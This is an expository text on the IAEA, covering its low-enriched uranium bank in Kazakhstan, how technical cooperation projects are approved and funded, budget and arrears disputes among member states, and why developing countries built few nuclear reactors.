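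The country then signs a supply agreement and pays the full cost of replacing what it takes, so that the Agency can refill the bank. The bank therefore guarantees access without subsidizing the fuel. Uranium and enrichment cost far more now than when the Agency bought its stock in 2018, and the customer would pay the current price. Under the agreement, the country may use the LEU only as fuel for the plant that has lost its supply. It may not enrich the LEU further or send it abroad without the Agency's consent, and it may reprocess the spent fuel only in facilities and on conditions that the Agency has accepted.

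The Director General decides whether a country meets the criteria, and the states that supplied the uranium have no veto. Some supplier states argued that they should keep their usual consent rights, known as flags, over the material. The Secretariat replied that a reserve would not reassure anyone if a supplier could block its use, and it decided to buy only uranium free of such conditions.

Transport remains a problem because the customer takes ownership at the Ulba plant and must arrange to move the material out of Kazakhstan, which has no sea coast. In 2015 the main route out was by rail across Russia to St Petersburg, several thousand kilometres away, and the Agency signed an agreement with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, to keep the line open for the Agency's cargoes. Russia is also a leading exporter of reactor fuel, so a country that had lost its Russian supply might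 have to bring the replacement through Russia by rail.

The other problem is that the bank holds uranium hexafluoride, a waxy solid, whereas a reactor needs finished fuel assemblies built to its own design. Only a few companies can make the assemblies for each type of reactor. If the supplier that cut off the country was also the only maker of assemblies for its reactor, the bank's LEU alone would not restart the plant.

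### What 90 tonnes amounts to

The Agency says the stock is 90 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride. A full cylinder of the standard type holds about 2.3 tonnes of the compound, including about 1.5 tonnes of uranium. Sixty full cylinders would contain about 92 tonnes of uranium, so the official figure is more likely the weight of the uranium alone.

A reactor with an output of 1,000 megawatts contains roughly 70 to 90 tonnes of uranium. The bank could therefore fill one such reactor once, or refuel it several times, because operators replace only part of the core at each stop. Rauf counts three reloads. A modern reactor gets about 45 gigawatt-days of heat from each tonne of fuel, and about a third of the heat becomes electricity:

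90 tonnes × 45 gigawatt-days × 1/3 = 1,350 gigawatt-days, or about 32 terawatt-hours.

The bank's stock could generate about as much electricity as Ireland uses in a year. It would run a single 1,000-megawatt reactor for about four years, slightly longer than the three years for which the Agency estimates it could power a large city. A country with six such reactors would use it up in about eight months.

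The stock is also tiny compared with the market, which supplied more than 380 reloads a year when Rauf was writing. The Agency wanted it small because its rules say the bank must not distort commercial trade. At reactor grade, the bank's 90 tonnes of LEU contain at most about 4.5 tonnes of uranium-235, less than the United States alone offered the Agency in 1959.

### A way to talk countries out of enrichment?

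Many developing states distrusted the plan from the start. They suspected that a promise of fuel would become an argument against letting them enrich their own uranium, and NTI's 2006 offer gave them some reason for suspicion. According to Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, NTI meant its reserve for countries that had chosen to rely on "foreign sources of fuel-supply services". NTI says that some IAEA members gave only token sums because they feared that endorsing the bank would eventually restrict their own enrichment programmes.

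NTI dropped the condition, and Charles Curtis said on its behalf that no country would have to set aside its enrichment programme to use the fuel. When the Board approved the bank in 2010, it said that fuel assurances would supplement the rights in Article IV of the NPT and would not limit any state's choices about its fuel cycle. A country with its own centrifuges can therefore apply to the bank on the same terms as one without them.

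This settles the legal question, but the critics were right about the motive. ElBaradei wanted fewer new enrichment plants, and Rauf writes that it would be inadvisable for dozens of countries to have them. The bank leaves the right to enrich intact, but in their view a country that can count on fuel from abroad has less reason to build a plant that could also make bomb material.

Whether the bank can dissuade governments from enriching their own uranium depends on how far they trust its guarantee. A country could expect help in a commercial dispute with its supplier, or in a political one unrelated to weapons, but an open safeguards issue at the IAEA's Board is enough to disqualify it, and the major fuel suppliers sit on the Board. Yet suspicion about weapons is also a likely reason for suppliers to cut a country off. The exclusion is reasonable, since the Agency could hardly send uranium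 to a state it was investigating, but it makes the guarantee weakest for the governments most inclined to enrich. The United Arab Emirates, which gave $10 million to the bank, had already decided to do without enrichment.

The bank is one of several such schemes. Russia has kept a reserve for IAEA members at Angarsk in Siberia since 2010. The United States has its own reserve, and Britain guarantees that it will not interrupt commercial enrichment contracts. Rauf considers them all partial measures. He thinks real security would require placing every enrichment and reprocessing plant under multinational control, which is close to what the Acheson–Lilienthal committee recommended in 1946.

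### A reserve that nobody has used

The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reported that, according to the Ulba plant, no country has asked for the uranium since the bank became fully operational in December 2019. The Agency's accounts for 2024 are consistent with this. A single reload would have brought in tens of millions, but the IAEA's *The Agency’s Financial Statements for 2024* (2025) lists revenue of €0.6 million for the bank. Expenses were €0.7 million, and exchange-rate and other gains left a surplus of €0.1 million. Running the bank costs about a thousandth of the Agency's total spending.

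The bank may be worth having even if it never sells any material, because it may reassure some governments. After Russia's invasion in 2022, however, Ukraine replaced Russian fuel for its reactors with fuel from the American company Westinghouse and did not need the bank. This suggests that countries will seldom qualify to use the bank while several suppliers are competing, because every other source must fail first.

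Kazakhstan may yet store nuclear material to keep it out of a weapons programme. In 2015 Rauf suggested that Iran donate its surplus LEU to the bank or sell it cheaply. In June 2026, RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center* reported that Kazakhstan had come up as a possible custodian of Iran's enriched uranium under a deal between Tehran and Washington. The bank holds only reactor-grade material, so uranium enriched to 60% would have to be diluted first or stored separately. Keeping Iran's uranium out of weapons would be closer to what Eisenhower proposed in 1953 than supplying a power plant that has run out of fuel.

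## How a technical cooperation project is requested, approved and delivered

No country has yet used the fuel bank, but most member states receive help through the technical cooperation (TC) programme. The Agency plans the programme in two-year cycles, and a request takes nearly two years to become a project. Suppose a middle-income country has one public cancer hospital, whose only radiotherapy machine is wearing out. The health ministry wants the IAEA to help it buy a new one and train people to run it. The next cycle open to new projects covers 2028 and 2029.

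### Getting onto the list

The ministry must first show that the project is part of a plan. Most recipients have a country programme framework, in which the government and the Agency agree on what the country should use nuclear techniques for over the next several years. Eight countries, including Brazil, Liberia and Pakistan, signed new ones during the 2025 General Conference, according to the IAEA. The Agency strongly encourages governments to have a framework but does not require one, and a national health plan can serve instead.

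On 16 February 2026 the IAEA invited governments to submit their programme notes, which list proposed projects, by 31 May. It advised them to budget for about as much as they had received in the previous cycle from the Technical Cooperation Fund, the voluntary fund that pays for most of the programme, minus whatever their continuing projects would use. A government therefore has to weigh the radiotherapy machine against the agriculture ministry's fruit-fly project before the IAEA sees either proposal.

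Detailed design began on 1 June. Four people do most of it: a national liaison officer in the government, a programme manager in Vienna, a specialist from one of the Agency's technical departments and a "counterpart", here probably the hospital's head of radiotherapy. They must state the problem, the expected results and the figures for judging whether the project worked. If the hospital treats 600 patients a year now, the target might be 1,000 a year by 2030.

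The IAEA's *TC Programme Quality Criteria* (2020) requires every project to meet a real need and belong to a national programme with strong government support. The nuclear technique must also do better than the alternatives or add something to them. Radiotherapy easily meets this requirement, but if a project aimed to control fruit flies by releasing males sterilised with radiation, its proposers would have to show what the technique adds to insecticide and traps.

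Under the IAEA guidelines for the 2026–27 cycle, governments submitted draft designs by the end of August 2024. The Secretariat finished a first review in January 2025 and ran quality checks in February and April. Governments sent in final designs in May, and the Board voted in November. On the same schedule, the hospital's draft would now be with the reviewers, and the Board would vote on it in November 2027.

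Earlier project designs had needed closer checking. The U.S. Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the TC programme in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009). The report cited a 2007 internal IAEA audit in which almost half of the sampled performance measures had no starting figure and half had no target.

Because the machine produces radiation, the Agency's safety department also checks whether the country meets the main international requirements for a national system of radiation safety, and the Agency will not send the machine until it does. The department relies on a database that both the government and the Secretariat fill in. Each government can see only its own entries.

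### The rules of 1979

*The Revised Guiding Principles and General Operating Rules to Govern the Provision* (1979), an IAEA document better known as INFCIRC/267, governs the technical cooperation programme. In *Strengthening of the Agency's technical cooperation activities* (2024), the IAEA's General Conference asked the Secretariat to "adhere strictly" to it. Delegates have not agreed a newer resolution on the programme. In September 2026 they failed to agree any of their five regular resolutions, according to Russia's mission in Vienna, quoted in RIA Novosti's *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026).

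INFCIRC/267 limits assistance to peaceful uses and excludes making nuclear weapons, any military purpose and any use that "could contribute to the proliferation of nuclear weapons". The requesting government defines the nature and scope of the help. The Agency gives help only to or through governments, so the hospital could not have applied by itself.

The rules list four "sensitive technological areas" but do not ban any civilian technology by name. The four are uranium enrichment, reprocessing, plutonium handling and heavy water production. Heavy water lets a reactor run on natural uranium and so make plutonium without enrichment. Help in these areas requires safeguards if it makes a "substantial contribution" to the recipient's project. The Secretariat judges this case by case, looking at the information and equipment supplied and the size of the project. If the government disagrees, the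 Board decides. Training courses and published information do not count as substantial contributions.

These provisions partly closed the gap left by the Agency's early decision that technical assistance did not need safeguards. They add nothing for a state whose safeguards agreement already covers the activity, as any comprehensive agreement in force does. They matter mainly for India, Israel and Pakistan, and for any NPT member that has not yet concluded its comprehensive agreement.

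Before help arrives, the government must also sign an agreement with the Agency that contains the conditions the Statute requires. The current form is the Revised Supplementary Agreement, and one covers all of a country's TC projects. The Agency has provided reactors and fuel under separate "project and supply agreements".

### Who looks for a weapons risk

The Secretariat sees the whole design of a project, and since 2004 its Department of Safeguards has reviewed TC proposals for proliferation risk, along with every purchase requested under projects already running. This is one of the few places where the Agency's promotion and safeguards work meet day to day. The department keeps its findings confidential, even from governments on the Board. When American auditors asked how many proposals the department had flagged, the Agency declined to say, so the auditors could not judge whether the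 screening worked.

Other governments have had much less information about proposals. Experts at American national laboratories reviewed 1,565 proposals between 1998 and 2006, and had only the title for 1,519 of them. Titles can be misleading. In 2006 Iran requested help with its heavy-water reactor at Arak under the title "Strengthening Safety Capabilities for the Construction of a Research Reactor". The Secretariat approved the proposal, but the Board turned it down after the United States and others objected.

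The laboratories had concerns about 43 of the proposals, and the Agency approved at least 34 of those. For some of the 43, the experts only needed more information, so the approvals are weaker evidence of danger than they seem. The State Department might have resolved the concerns privately, but it could produce records only for the Arak case.

The laboratory experts also thought the list of four sensitive areas was too short. They told the auditors that knowledge of how to design an ordinary power reactor could help a country build one for making plutonium. A hot cell, a shielded chamber for handling highly radioactive material, can produce medical isotopes but can also serve a weapons programme, so reviewers need its technical specifications to judge the risk. The hospital's machine and most TC projects don't raise this problem.

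### What a Board member can do

While a project is being designed, only the requesting government and the Secretariat see its contents. In the last cycle, member states received the programme documents in October. The Board's Technical Assistance and Cooperation Committee reviewed them in November, and the Board approved the programme the same month.

A government that objects to a project can question the Secretariat, ask for assurances about monitoring or vote against the project. It has no veto because the Board decides by majority, although members normally approve the programme by consensus. An objection therefore succeeds only if other members join it, as they did over Arak. In 2008 the United States had doubts about a Syrian power-plant study but settled for assurances that the Agency would monitor it closely.

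Approval covers a project's entire life. After approval, the Director General may change a project if the government agrees and the project's nature and main objective stay the same, but any change to a project that requires safeguards must go back to the Board. The Director General, rather than the Board, approves fellowships and reports on them later.

### From approval to a working machine

The government must now pay national participation costs of 5% of the core funding for each new national project, with at least half due before work starts. The least developed countries pay nothing. On a project with €400,000 of core funding, the health ministry would owe €20,000, at least €10,000 of it before work starts.

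That budget would not buy a modern radiotherapy machine and the shielded room it needs. The Agency expects governments and donors to help pay for large items, and the Board can approve parts of a project before anyone has offered the money for them. These unfunded parts are called "footnote-a/" components. The G-77 (2025), speaking with China for most developing states at the IAEA, put them at €69.3 million for 2026. In November 2027 the Board might therefore approve the hospital's project with funding for the training but not yet for the machine.

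If the money comes, the Agency places the order. The government must clear the machine through customs, pay any taxes, move it from the port, and insure and maintain it. According to the G-77, the Agency's internal evaluators found that procurement was the leading cause of delay in TC projects. Meanwhile, the hospital's medical physicists and radiographers can train abroad on fellowships, and visiting experts can check the shielding and help bring the machine into use. Governments outside the project can hold it up by refusing an export licence or a visa, and developing states complain that some do so arbitrarily. If the Agency has not committed the money within two years, the Director General may cancel the project after consulting the recipient government.

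The project team reports on progress every year. After the project closes, the hospital and its government are responsible for keeping the machine running. In 2009 the auditors found that the Agency did not systematically check whether recipients had kept up a project's work two or five years after it closed. Nor did it track whether former fellows were still doing peaceful work, though it had surveyed some of them in 2005, mainly to improve the programme. The lack of tracking hardly matters for a radiographer, but it could for an engineer who had studied nuclear fuel.

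### The quarrel over conditions

In June 2026 the G-77 (2026) told the Board that technical cooperation should not be "subject to any form of conditionality". It said that nuclear security (protecting nuclear and radioactive material from theft and sabotage) should not be a condition for projects, and that the screening rules in INFCIRC/267 were sufficient.

Taken literally, this would rule out much of what the programme already does. The health ministry has promised peaceful use, signed an agreement, met radiation safety standards and paid a fee. INFCIRC/267 applies the Agency's recommendations on physical protection to nuclear facilities, equipment and materials directly related to the programme. It forbids only political, economic, military or other conditions "incompatible with" the Statute. The developing states' actual objection is to tests of the country as a whole, such as whether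 it has accepted an Additional Protocol. Bhabha made a similar objection in 1956, that the obligations fall only on countries that need help.

The opposing view is that the Agency can learn something from a government's record that it can't learn from the design of a single project. The GAO auditors argued that proposals should not be judged on technical merit without considering politics, because some of the equipment and training could also be used for weapons work. They counted $55.7 million of assistance between 1997 and 2007 to Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, which the United States then listed as sponsors of terrorism. India, Israel and Pakistan received another $24.6 million. In 2007, 46% of the money went to states and territories without an Additional Protocol in force.

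Agency officials replied that the Statute does not require recipients to have joined the NPT, and that the Secretariat could not add conditions without a decision by member states. The head of the TC department told the auditors that "there are no good countries and there are no bad countries" in the programme. The auditors wanted Congress to consider withholding the American share of spending in the four listed states. The State Department strongly opposed this, arguing that contributions to the fund are pooled, so withholding some would not stop any particular project, and that nobody had shown that a TC project in those states had helped a weapons programme. The auditors answered that the government knew too little about the projects to be sure. The State Department did ask the Agency each year to give preference to NPT members and to take safeguards agreements into account.

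The auditors' criticism of the lack of information was stronger than their case for conditions on assistance. Seventeen recipients had no comprehensive safeguards agreement in force in 2007. Thirteen of them were NPT members that had missed the treaty's deadline, but these included Benin, Chad and Sierra Leone, which had no significant nuclear industry. Cutting off their assistance would have harmed patients and farmers more than it helped inspectors. Argentina and Brazil had substantial nuclear industries and no Additional Protocol, but each received only about $1.5 million that year, too little for conditions on the money to change national policy. Giving Board members fuller proposals earlier would have reduced the risk more, though requesting governments might have objected.

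Donors can already set some conditions of their own. Under INFCIRC/267, when a member state funds a special project, its agreement with the Agency determines who is eligible, provided the terms are compatible with the Statute. A donor could therefore fund footnote-a/ components only in countries with an Additional Protocol. The G-77 says such gifts are too unpredictable to replace the common fund, and its members have a further reason to prefer the fund because donors can choose who benefits from their gifts.

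Politics can also add a recipient. In September 2025 the General Conference adopted an Arab Group resolution to extend the TC programme for Palestine, an observer rather than a member, to the Gaza Strip. Egypt's foreign ministry said that 93 countries voted in favour, according to Ahram Online's *IAEA adopts Egypt-led resolution to boost technical assistance for Palestine* (2025). Two months later 51 countries, including Britain, Italy and China, made a joint statement at the Board supporting urgent and long-term help, according to UNA's *51 countries call on the International Atomic Energy Agency to provide urgent* (2025).

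The vote did not create a project. In June 2026 the G-77 was still stressing that the Board's endorsement and money were needed, while Palestinian officials and the Secretariat discussed a possible project outside the normal cycle, covering health, farming, water and food safety. The 1979 rules set aside a small reserve for late requests but capped it at $25,000 a project, so any substantial work in Gaza would need donors. Developing states can support the resolution and still oppose conditions on assistance, because the resolution offers help without attaching any. But it weakens the claim that technical merit alone decides who gets assistance.

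## Who pays for technical cooperation, and the fights over it

The IAEA funds its two jobs differently. The regular budget, to which every member must contribute, pays for safeguards, while the technical cooperation (TC) programme depends on voluntary payments, most of them into the Technical Cooperation Fund (TCF). The Board can therefore approve a hospital's radiotherapy project and still leave the hospital waiting for a donor to buy the machine. Safeguards inspectors seldom have to wait for funding in this way. Developing states have complained about this arrangement for decades, and they have sometimes used the safeguards budget as leverage to change it.

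The arrangement goes back to Article XIV of the Statute, which treats inspections as an administrative expense, like staff and meetings. The Board apportions these expenses among the members, as the Congressional Research Service's *IAEA Budget and U.S. Contributions* explains. Countries that received materials or equipment through the Agency were supposed to pay for them, with voluntary contributions reducing the bill. That suited the early drafters' idea of the Agency as a trading company. Once the Agency began giving away training, advice and equipment instead, voluntary contributions had to cover nearly all the cost.

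Under the IAEA's financial rules, a member must pay its regular dues in full within thirty days of the Director General's request, or by the first day of the year if that is later. A member more than two years behind on these dues loses its vote, but a member can keep its vote without giving anything to the Technical Cooperation Fund (TCF).

### How members set and share the target

Governments agree on a target for the TCF in advance, and the General Conference approves it. Since 1961 the Conference has recommended that each member pay a share of the target based on the scale for regular dues. The target for 2024 was €96 million, according to the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025). The United States' share was 25%, or €24 million, and China's was 14.7%, or €14.1 million. Together with Japan and Germany, the two countries accounted for more than half of the target. The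 smallest shares were €960.

The Agency measures success by the rate of attainment, which is the year's payments divided by the target:

€91,174,240 ÷ €96,000,000 = 95.0%

Of the IAEA's 177 members in 2024, 111 paid at least their full share, 16 paid part of it and 50 paid nothing. Free-riding was less serious than the number of non-payers suggests, because most of them had tiny shares. Spain, Chile, Iran, New Zealand and Colombia accounted for almost 90% of the money that the 50 did not pay, and the other 45 had combined shares of only about €450,000. Spain had a share of €1.97 million, pledged €470,000 and had paid nothing by the end of the year. Some poor countries paid far more than the Agency asked. Cameroon, for example, gave €62,533 against a share of €11,520.

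A high rate of attainment shows that governments paid roughly what they had agreed to pay, but it is much weaker evidence that they had agreed on enough. The rate never fell below 92% from 2016 to 2024. Over that period the target rose by about 14% while consumer prices in the euro area rose by roughly a quarter, so even a fully paid fund would have bought less in 2024 than in 2016. The Agency also gained 20 members in the past ten years.

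The same weakness appeared in 2025. In June 2026 the G-77 noted that the rate of attainment had reached 99.6% of the target by 31 December. In the same statement it expressed concern that the programme's total new resources had fallen from the year before, as had new extrabudgetary money (gifts outside both the regular budget and the TCF).

### The budget for 2026

*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) puts the operational part of the regular budget at €436.1 million for 2026. Another €6.0 million goes to buildings and other large investments. The table compares the operational budget with the money the Agency expects for TC projects.

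| Purpose | € million in 2026 | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Verification (safeguards) | 171.4 | all members, as binding dues |
| Nuclear power, fuel cycle and nuclear science | 47.7 | all members, as binding dues |
| Nuclear techniques for development and the environment | 48.5 | all members, as binding dues |
| Nuclear safety and security | 42.8 | all members, as binding dues |
| Policy, management and administration | 94.6 | all members, as binding dues |
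| Management of technical cooperation | 31.1 | all members, as binding dues |
| TC projects: core funding | 92.1 | mainly members' voluntary payments to the TCF |
| TC projects: participation costs | 2.0 | recipient governments |
| TC projects: extrabudgetary money | 35.0 | mainly donors, for purposes they choose |

Verification takes 39% of the operational regular budget. VCDNP's *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process* (2023) gives the same share for the 2024–25 budget request and attributes the long-term growth in safeguards spending to the rising number of states and facilities under inspection. Managing technical cooperation takes 7%. The TC projects themselves should have €129.1 million, none of it from binding dues.

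Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) complained in July that a "hyperfocus on safeguards" takes most of the regular budget and leaves technical cooperation (TC) dependent on gifts. Safeguards are by far the largest item, but at 39% they don't take most of the budget. Most of the money for TC projects comes from the common Technical Cooperation Fund (TCF), and Iran paid none of its €342,720 share of that fund in 2024. The G-77 makes a better argument by comparing the TCF with the money available for all the Agency's non-promotional work. On the 2026 figures, verification alone gets nearly twice as much as the core funding for TC projects.

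Even that comparison leaves out much of the Agency's promotional work. The programmes for nuclear power and nuclear techniques pay for, among other things, scientists who advise on TC projects. Together with the management of technical cooperation, they receive €127.3 million in binding dues. Adding the €129.1 million for projects gives about €256 million, considerably more than the regular budget for verification. This total counts promotion generously, since much of the work on nuclear power serves countries that already have reactors, and scientists' salaries do not provide equipment such as radiotherapy machines. But promotion as a whole is not underfunded relative to inspections. Project delivery, which developing states value most, lacks guaranteed money.

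The comparison also leaves out the equipment, expert help and cash that some governments give the inspectors on top of their dues. For 2026, the Agency lists €159.4 million of planned operational work across its programmes that the regular budget does not cover and that it must find donors to fund.

Nuclear security is a priority for Western governments, yet it has depended on voluntary contributions even more than technical cooperation has. In the mid-2000s, as the Arms Control Association reported, ElBaradei complained that "highly unpredictable" voluntary contributions paid for 90% of the security budget. In May 2026 the EU (2026) still considered the Agency's security work overly reliant on extrabudgetary money. The major payers have kept the binding budget small and paid extra for the work they cared about, including some of the policing, so the division between binding and voluntary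 money does not simply follow the division between what rich and poor countries want.

### Why recipients distrust gifts

Extrabudgetary money for the TC programme grew from €11.9 million in 2015 to €34.1 million in 2024, and its share of all TC resources rose from 15% to 25%. The United States gave €15.4 million, or 45%, of the extrabudgetary money in 2024. Including its payment to the TCF, it provided nearly 30% of everything the programme received that year.

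The growth was very uneven. Extrabudgetary money fell to €12.3 million in 2019, jumped to €44.1 million in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and dropped by nearly half to €23.5 million in 2021. Payments to the TCF stayed between about €81 million and €85 million in those three years. Such swings make it hard to plan the programme, which is done two years at a time. The Agency as a whole has the same problem. In 2024 its voluntary monetary contributions of all kinds fell by €31.9 million, or 11.4%, according to the IAEA's accounts, while revenue from binding dues rose by 2%.

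Recipients also object that donors alone decide where their gifts go, whereas recipients help decide how the Agency spends the TCF because they sit on the Board and vote in the General Conference. Australia provided more than €1.188 million in extrabudgetary and in-kind support in 2025. In *Agenda item 3* (Australian Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna, 2026), its delegate placed "particular emphasis" on the Asia-Pacific region and urged that resources go mainly to the countries with the greatest development needs. Both positions are reasonable for an Australian government, but the regional emphasis does nothing for a hospital in West Africa, and a middle-income country may lose out if resources go mainly to the neediest.

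Donors reply that the money would not otherwise exist. A ministry may find it easier to defend a grant for cancer treatment in neighbouring countries than a larger payment into the TCF, and officials can show parliament what the grant bought. The figures partly support the donors. Payments to the TCF rose from €79.0 million in 2016 to €91.2 million in 2024 while gifts were also growing, so the gifts did not obviously replace them. After inflation, however, the TCF's income shrank by about 8%, and nearly all the real growth in the programme came from money that donors control.

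Even if all of the €35.0 million in gifts expected for 2026 went to the unfunded footnote-a/ components, which is unlikely, it would cover only about half of their €69.3 million cost.

Some of the extrabudgetary total comes from recipients rather than donors. Under "government cost-sharing", a government pays the Agency to carry out projects in its own country. This can suit a government that has money but lacks the expertise to specify and buy complicated equipment, but it does little for the poorest members.

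### Sufficient, assured and predictable

Developing states want the TC programme to have "sufficient, assured and predictable" funding, a phrase the General Conference has used repeatedly in its resolutions. The G-77 told the Board in June 2026 that the programme still lacked such funding. In the early 1980s developing states went further and pressed for technical assistance to be funded from the regular budget or an equally dependable source. The main payers would not accept a binding charge, so members settled on voluntary targets agreed some years ahead.

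The payers have an economic argument for the distinction. When inspectors confirm that a country is not diverting plutonium, all its neighbours benefit, including those that paid nothing, so a compulsory charge is the natural way to pay for inspections. A radiotherapy machine mainly benefits the country that gets it. The G-77 answers that promotion is the Agency's "main statutory function". It can also point to the NPT bargain, since the Agency's finances repeat the treaty's imbalance between a firm Article III and a vague Article IV. The economic argument explains well why safeguards need compulsory funding, but not why states should have to rely on goodwill to receive their side of the bargain.

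The payers were trying to limit the cost of international organisations generally. *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, a Korea Times article by John Carlson and John Tilemann, describes the effort. Tilemann was chief of staff to the IAEA Directors General Hans Blix and ElBaradei. From the 1960s the largest Western contributors consulted one another in the Geneva Group, and in the 1980s they began to impose "zero real growth" across the UN system, which let budgets rise with inflation but no faster. The limit applied whatever an organisation's tasks were, and the IAEA's were growing, with more members to serve and harder inspections in Iraq and later Iran.

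Zero real growth also gave developing states bargaining power. Budget decisions need a two-thirds majority in the General Conference, where developing states have most of the votes, and the Board prefers to agree budgets by consensus. If Western governments wanted an exception for safeguards, other members could ask for something in exchange, usually more money for technical cooperation. In the best-known exchange, in 2003, the Board ended a long period of zero real growth with an increase mainly for safeguards, in a package that also provided for higher TCF targets.

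Although no government has to pay toward the voluntary target, members paid at least 92% of it in every year from 2015 to 2024, so raising it has usually brought in money. A higher target has therefore been a better exchange for a higher binding budget than it appears.

The two budgets have continued to move roughly together. The regular operating budget was about €370 million in 2017, and the Agency's revenue from binding dues was €423.3 million in 2024, about 14% more. The TCF target rose 13% over the same period, from €84.9 million to €96.0 million. This could be because governments linked the two budgets or because they made similar allowances for inflation in both, and the totals alone aren't enough to tell which.

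The United States, like developing states, can be an obstacle to larger safeguards budgets. In 2017 Yukiya Amano, then Director General, asked for a 2.1% increase in the regular budget and warned that without it the Agency could not carry out its verification work in Iran. At the time the Trump administration was considering deep cuts to American funding for the UN and affiliated agencies, according to the Southeast Missourian's *UN atomic chief Iran inspections at risk without more money*. Members of Congress from both parties resisted the proposed cuts.

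### Withholding by law

Section 307 of the Foreign Assistance Act bars the United States from paying its proportionate share of international organisations' programmes in certain places, including Cuba, Iran and North Korea. From the early 1980s this reduced the American payment to the TCF. Congress exempted the IAEA in 1994 but later restored the restriction for most Agency projects in Cuba, and for projects in Iran if the Secretary of State finds that they conflict with American non-proliferation goals or could help Iran towards a weapon. The restriction largely excludes inspections and safety work.

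If the Agency spent €1 million on ordinary projects in Cuba, the United States, with a 25% share, would withhold €250,000. Because contributions are pooled, every recipient would bear a little of the loss. The sums are also small. In 2024 the United States paid all but about €336,000 of its €24 million share, so it withheld at most that much.

### Zero nominal growth and late dues

The Geneva Group's policy later hardened into "zero nominal growth", which keeps the budget at the same number of euros and lets inflation reduce what it buys. For 2026–27 the Secretariat proposed zero real growth, and member states cut this to zero nominal growth. The regular budget stays at €442.1 million, its 2025 level, although the proposal had allowed for prices rising by 3.8% a year. The losses accumulate:

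2026: €442.1 million × 1.038 = €458.9 million, a shortfall of €16.8 million

2027: €458.9 million × 1.038 = €476.3 million, a shortfall of €34.2 million

Together these make up the €51.0 million that the IAEA says members cut from its proposal. The Agency has found €4.4 million in efficiencies over the two years, less than a tenth of that. In May 2026 the EU warned that repeated budgets of this kind were real cuts and would not be sustainable, but still supported the 2027 budget "in the spirit of consensus".

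More urgently, members have not paid even the frozen amount on time. The Agency had already run short in September 2023, when Grossi said he did not know whether he could pay salaries a month later (World Nuclear News, *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*). Payments improved in 2024, but by November 2025 Grossi was again describing a serious liquidity situation, according to the EU (2025), whose members had all paid in full. In May 2026 unpaid regular dues stood at €124.2 million, nearly a third of what the Agency had assessed for 2025. The EU (2026) called the increase unprecedented.

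In June Grossi told the Board that the Agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not yet paid for the year, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). In September Carlson and Tilemann blamed the United States and China, which together account for 45% of the budget and have increasingly failed to pay on time. The American delay is partly habitual, as the United States has for decades paid its dues to many international organisations late in the calendar year, from a budget that begins in October.

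Carlson and Tilemann say the delays "amount to bullying behaviour" and could give the two governments undue influence over the Agency's work. That influence is a real risk, but there is little sign that anyone singled out the IAEA. The UN's regular budget also had cash only until mid-August, according to the United Nations' *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time*. Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget in November, largely because of American arrears, and might have to pause its work destroying munitions in Syria. American policy may also be hardening towards verification in particular. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, described reported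 limits on funding for two leading non-proliferation agencies, although the State Department had said that their work directly advanced American security.

The Secretariat wants to raise its Working Capital Fund, a reserve for covering late payments, to one-twelfth of the regular budget, or about €37 million. The EU supports this. A fund of that size would have covered less than a third of the dues outstanding in May. Members expect to discuss the details in 2027.

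The cash crisis also affects technical cooperation, although the TCF has its own money. Binding dues pay the staff who manage the projects and many of the scientists who advise on them. If the Agency can't pay them, a hospital's project stalls even when the money for its machine is available. Safeguards agreements also oblige the Agency to carry out inspections, so it has more freedom to postpone a training course than to cut inspections.

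Late dues weaken the old case for moving technical cooperation into the regular budget. In 2025 members paid 99.6% of the voluntary target for the Technical Cooperation Fund (TCF), while falling further behind than ever on the dues they legally owed. Some of the unpaid dues may date from earlier years, and the sums are very different, so the comparison makes the TCF look a little better than it should. But if developing states had won their argument in the 1980s, technical cooperation would now be subject to zero nominal growth and the same late payments as inspections. Its funding would be more secure in law but, at the moment, probably less predictable.

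## From reactors to hospitals, farms and water

Most of the money that governments put into technical cooperation now pays for medicine, farming and training. The Agency's founding governments had expected it mainly to bring reactors to countries short of electricity, as Eisenhower proposed in 1953, and its staff expected the same for about twenty years. In 1960 they held a conference in Vienna on small and medium-sized power reactors, which would have suited poorer countries best. In 1974 the Agency forecast more than 3,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity worldwide by 2000, but the actual total that year was about 350, most of it in industrial countries.

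### Why few developing countries built reactors

One obstacle was the size of their grids. If a power station shuts down suddenly, the others must make up the loss at once, so engineers prefer that no single unit supply more than about a tenth of a grid's capacity. A country with 500 megawatts in total could therefore use a reactor of about 50 megawatts. Manufacturers were moving in the other direction because a small reactor needs a control room, shielding and safety systems much as a large one does. A common engineering rule of thumb is that cost rises with size to the power of 0.6:

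cost of a 100-megawatt plant ÷ cost of a 1,000-megawatt plant = (100 ÷ 1,000)^0.6 ≈ 0.25

The small plant costs a quarter as much as the large one but produces only a tenth of the electricity, so each kilowatt of capacity costs about two and a half times as much. Building an oil or diesel station small raises its cost per kilowatt much less.

Debt was another obstacle. The owner of a nuclear plant spends most of the money before selling any electricity, and developing countries' governments usually had to borrow it abroad. Interest rates rose steeply around 1980, and many of these governments soon could not repay their existing loans.

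The Philippines ran into nearly all of these problems at Bataan, where work on a 620-megawatt American reactor began in 1976. President Ferdinand Marcos suspended construction in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and then let it resume. By the mid-1980s the plant was essentially complete and had cost about $2.3 billion, several times the early estimates. In 1986, the year of the Chernobyl disaster, a new government decided not to start it. The plant never produced any electricity, and the country finished paying for it in 2007. Bataan was an unusually bad bargain, since the site was near a volcano and the project faced allegations of bribery, but it showed other finance ministries how much a country could lose on a single plant.

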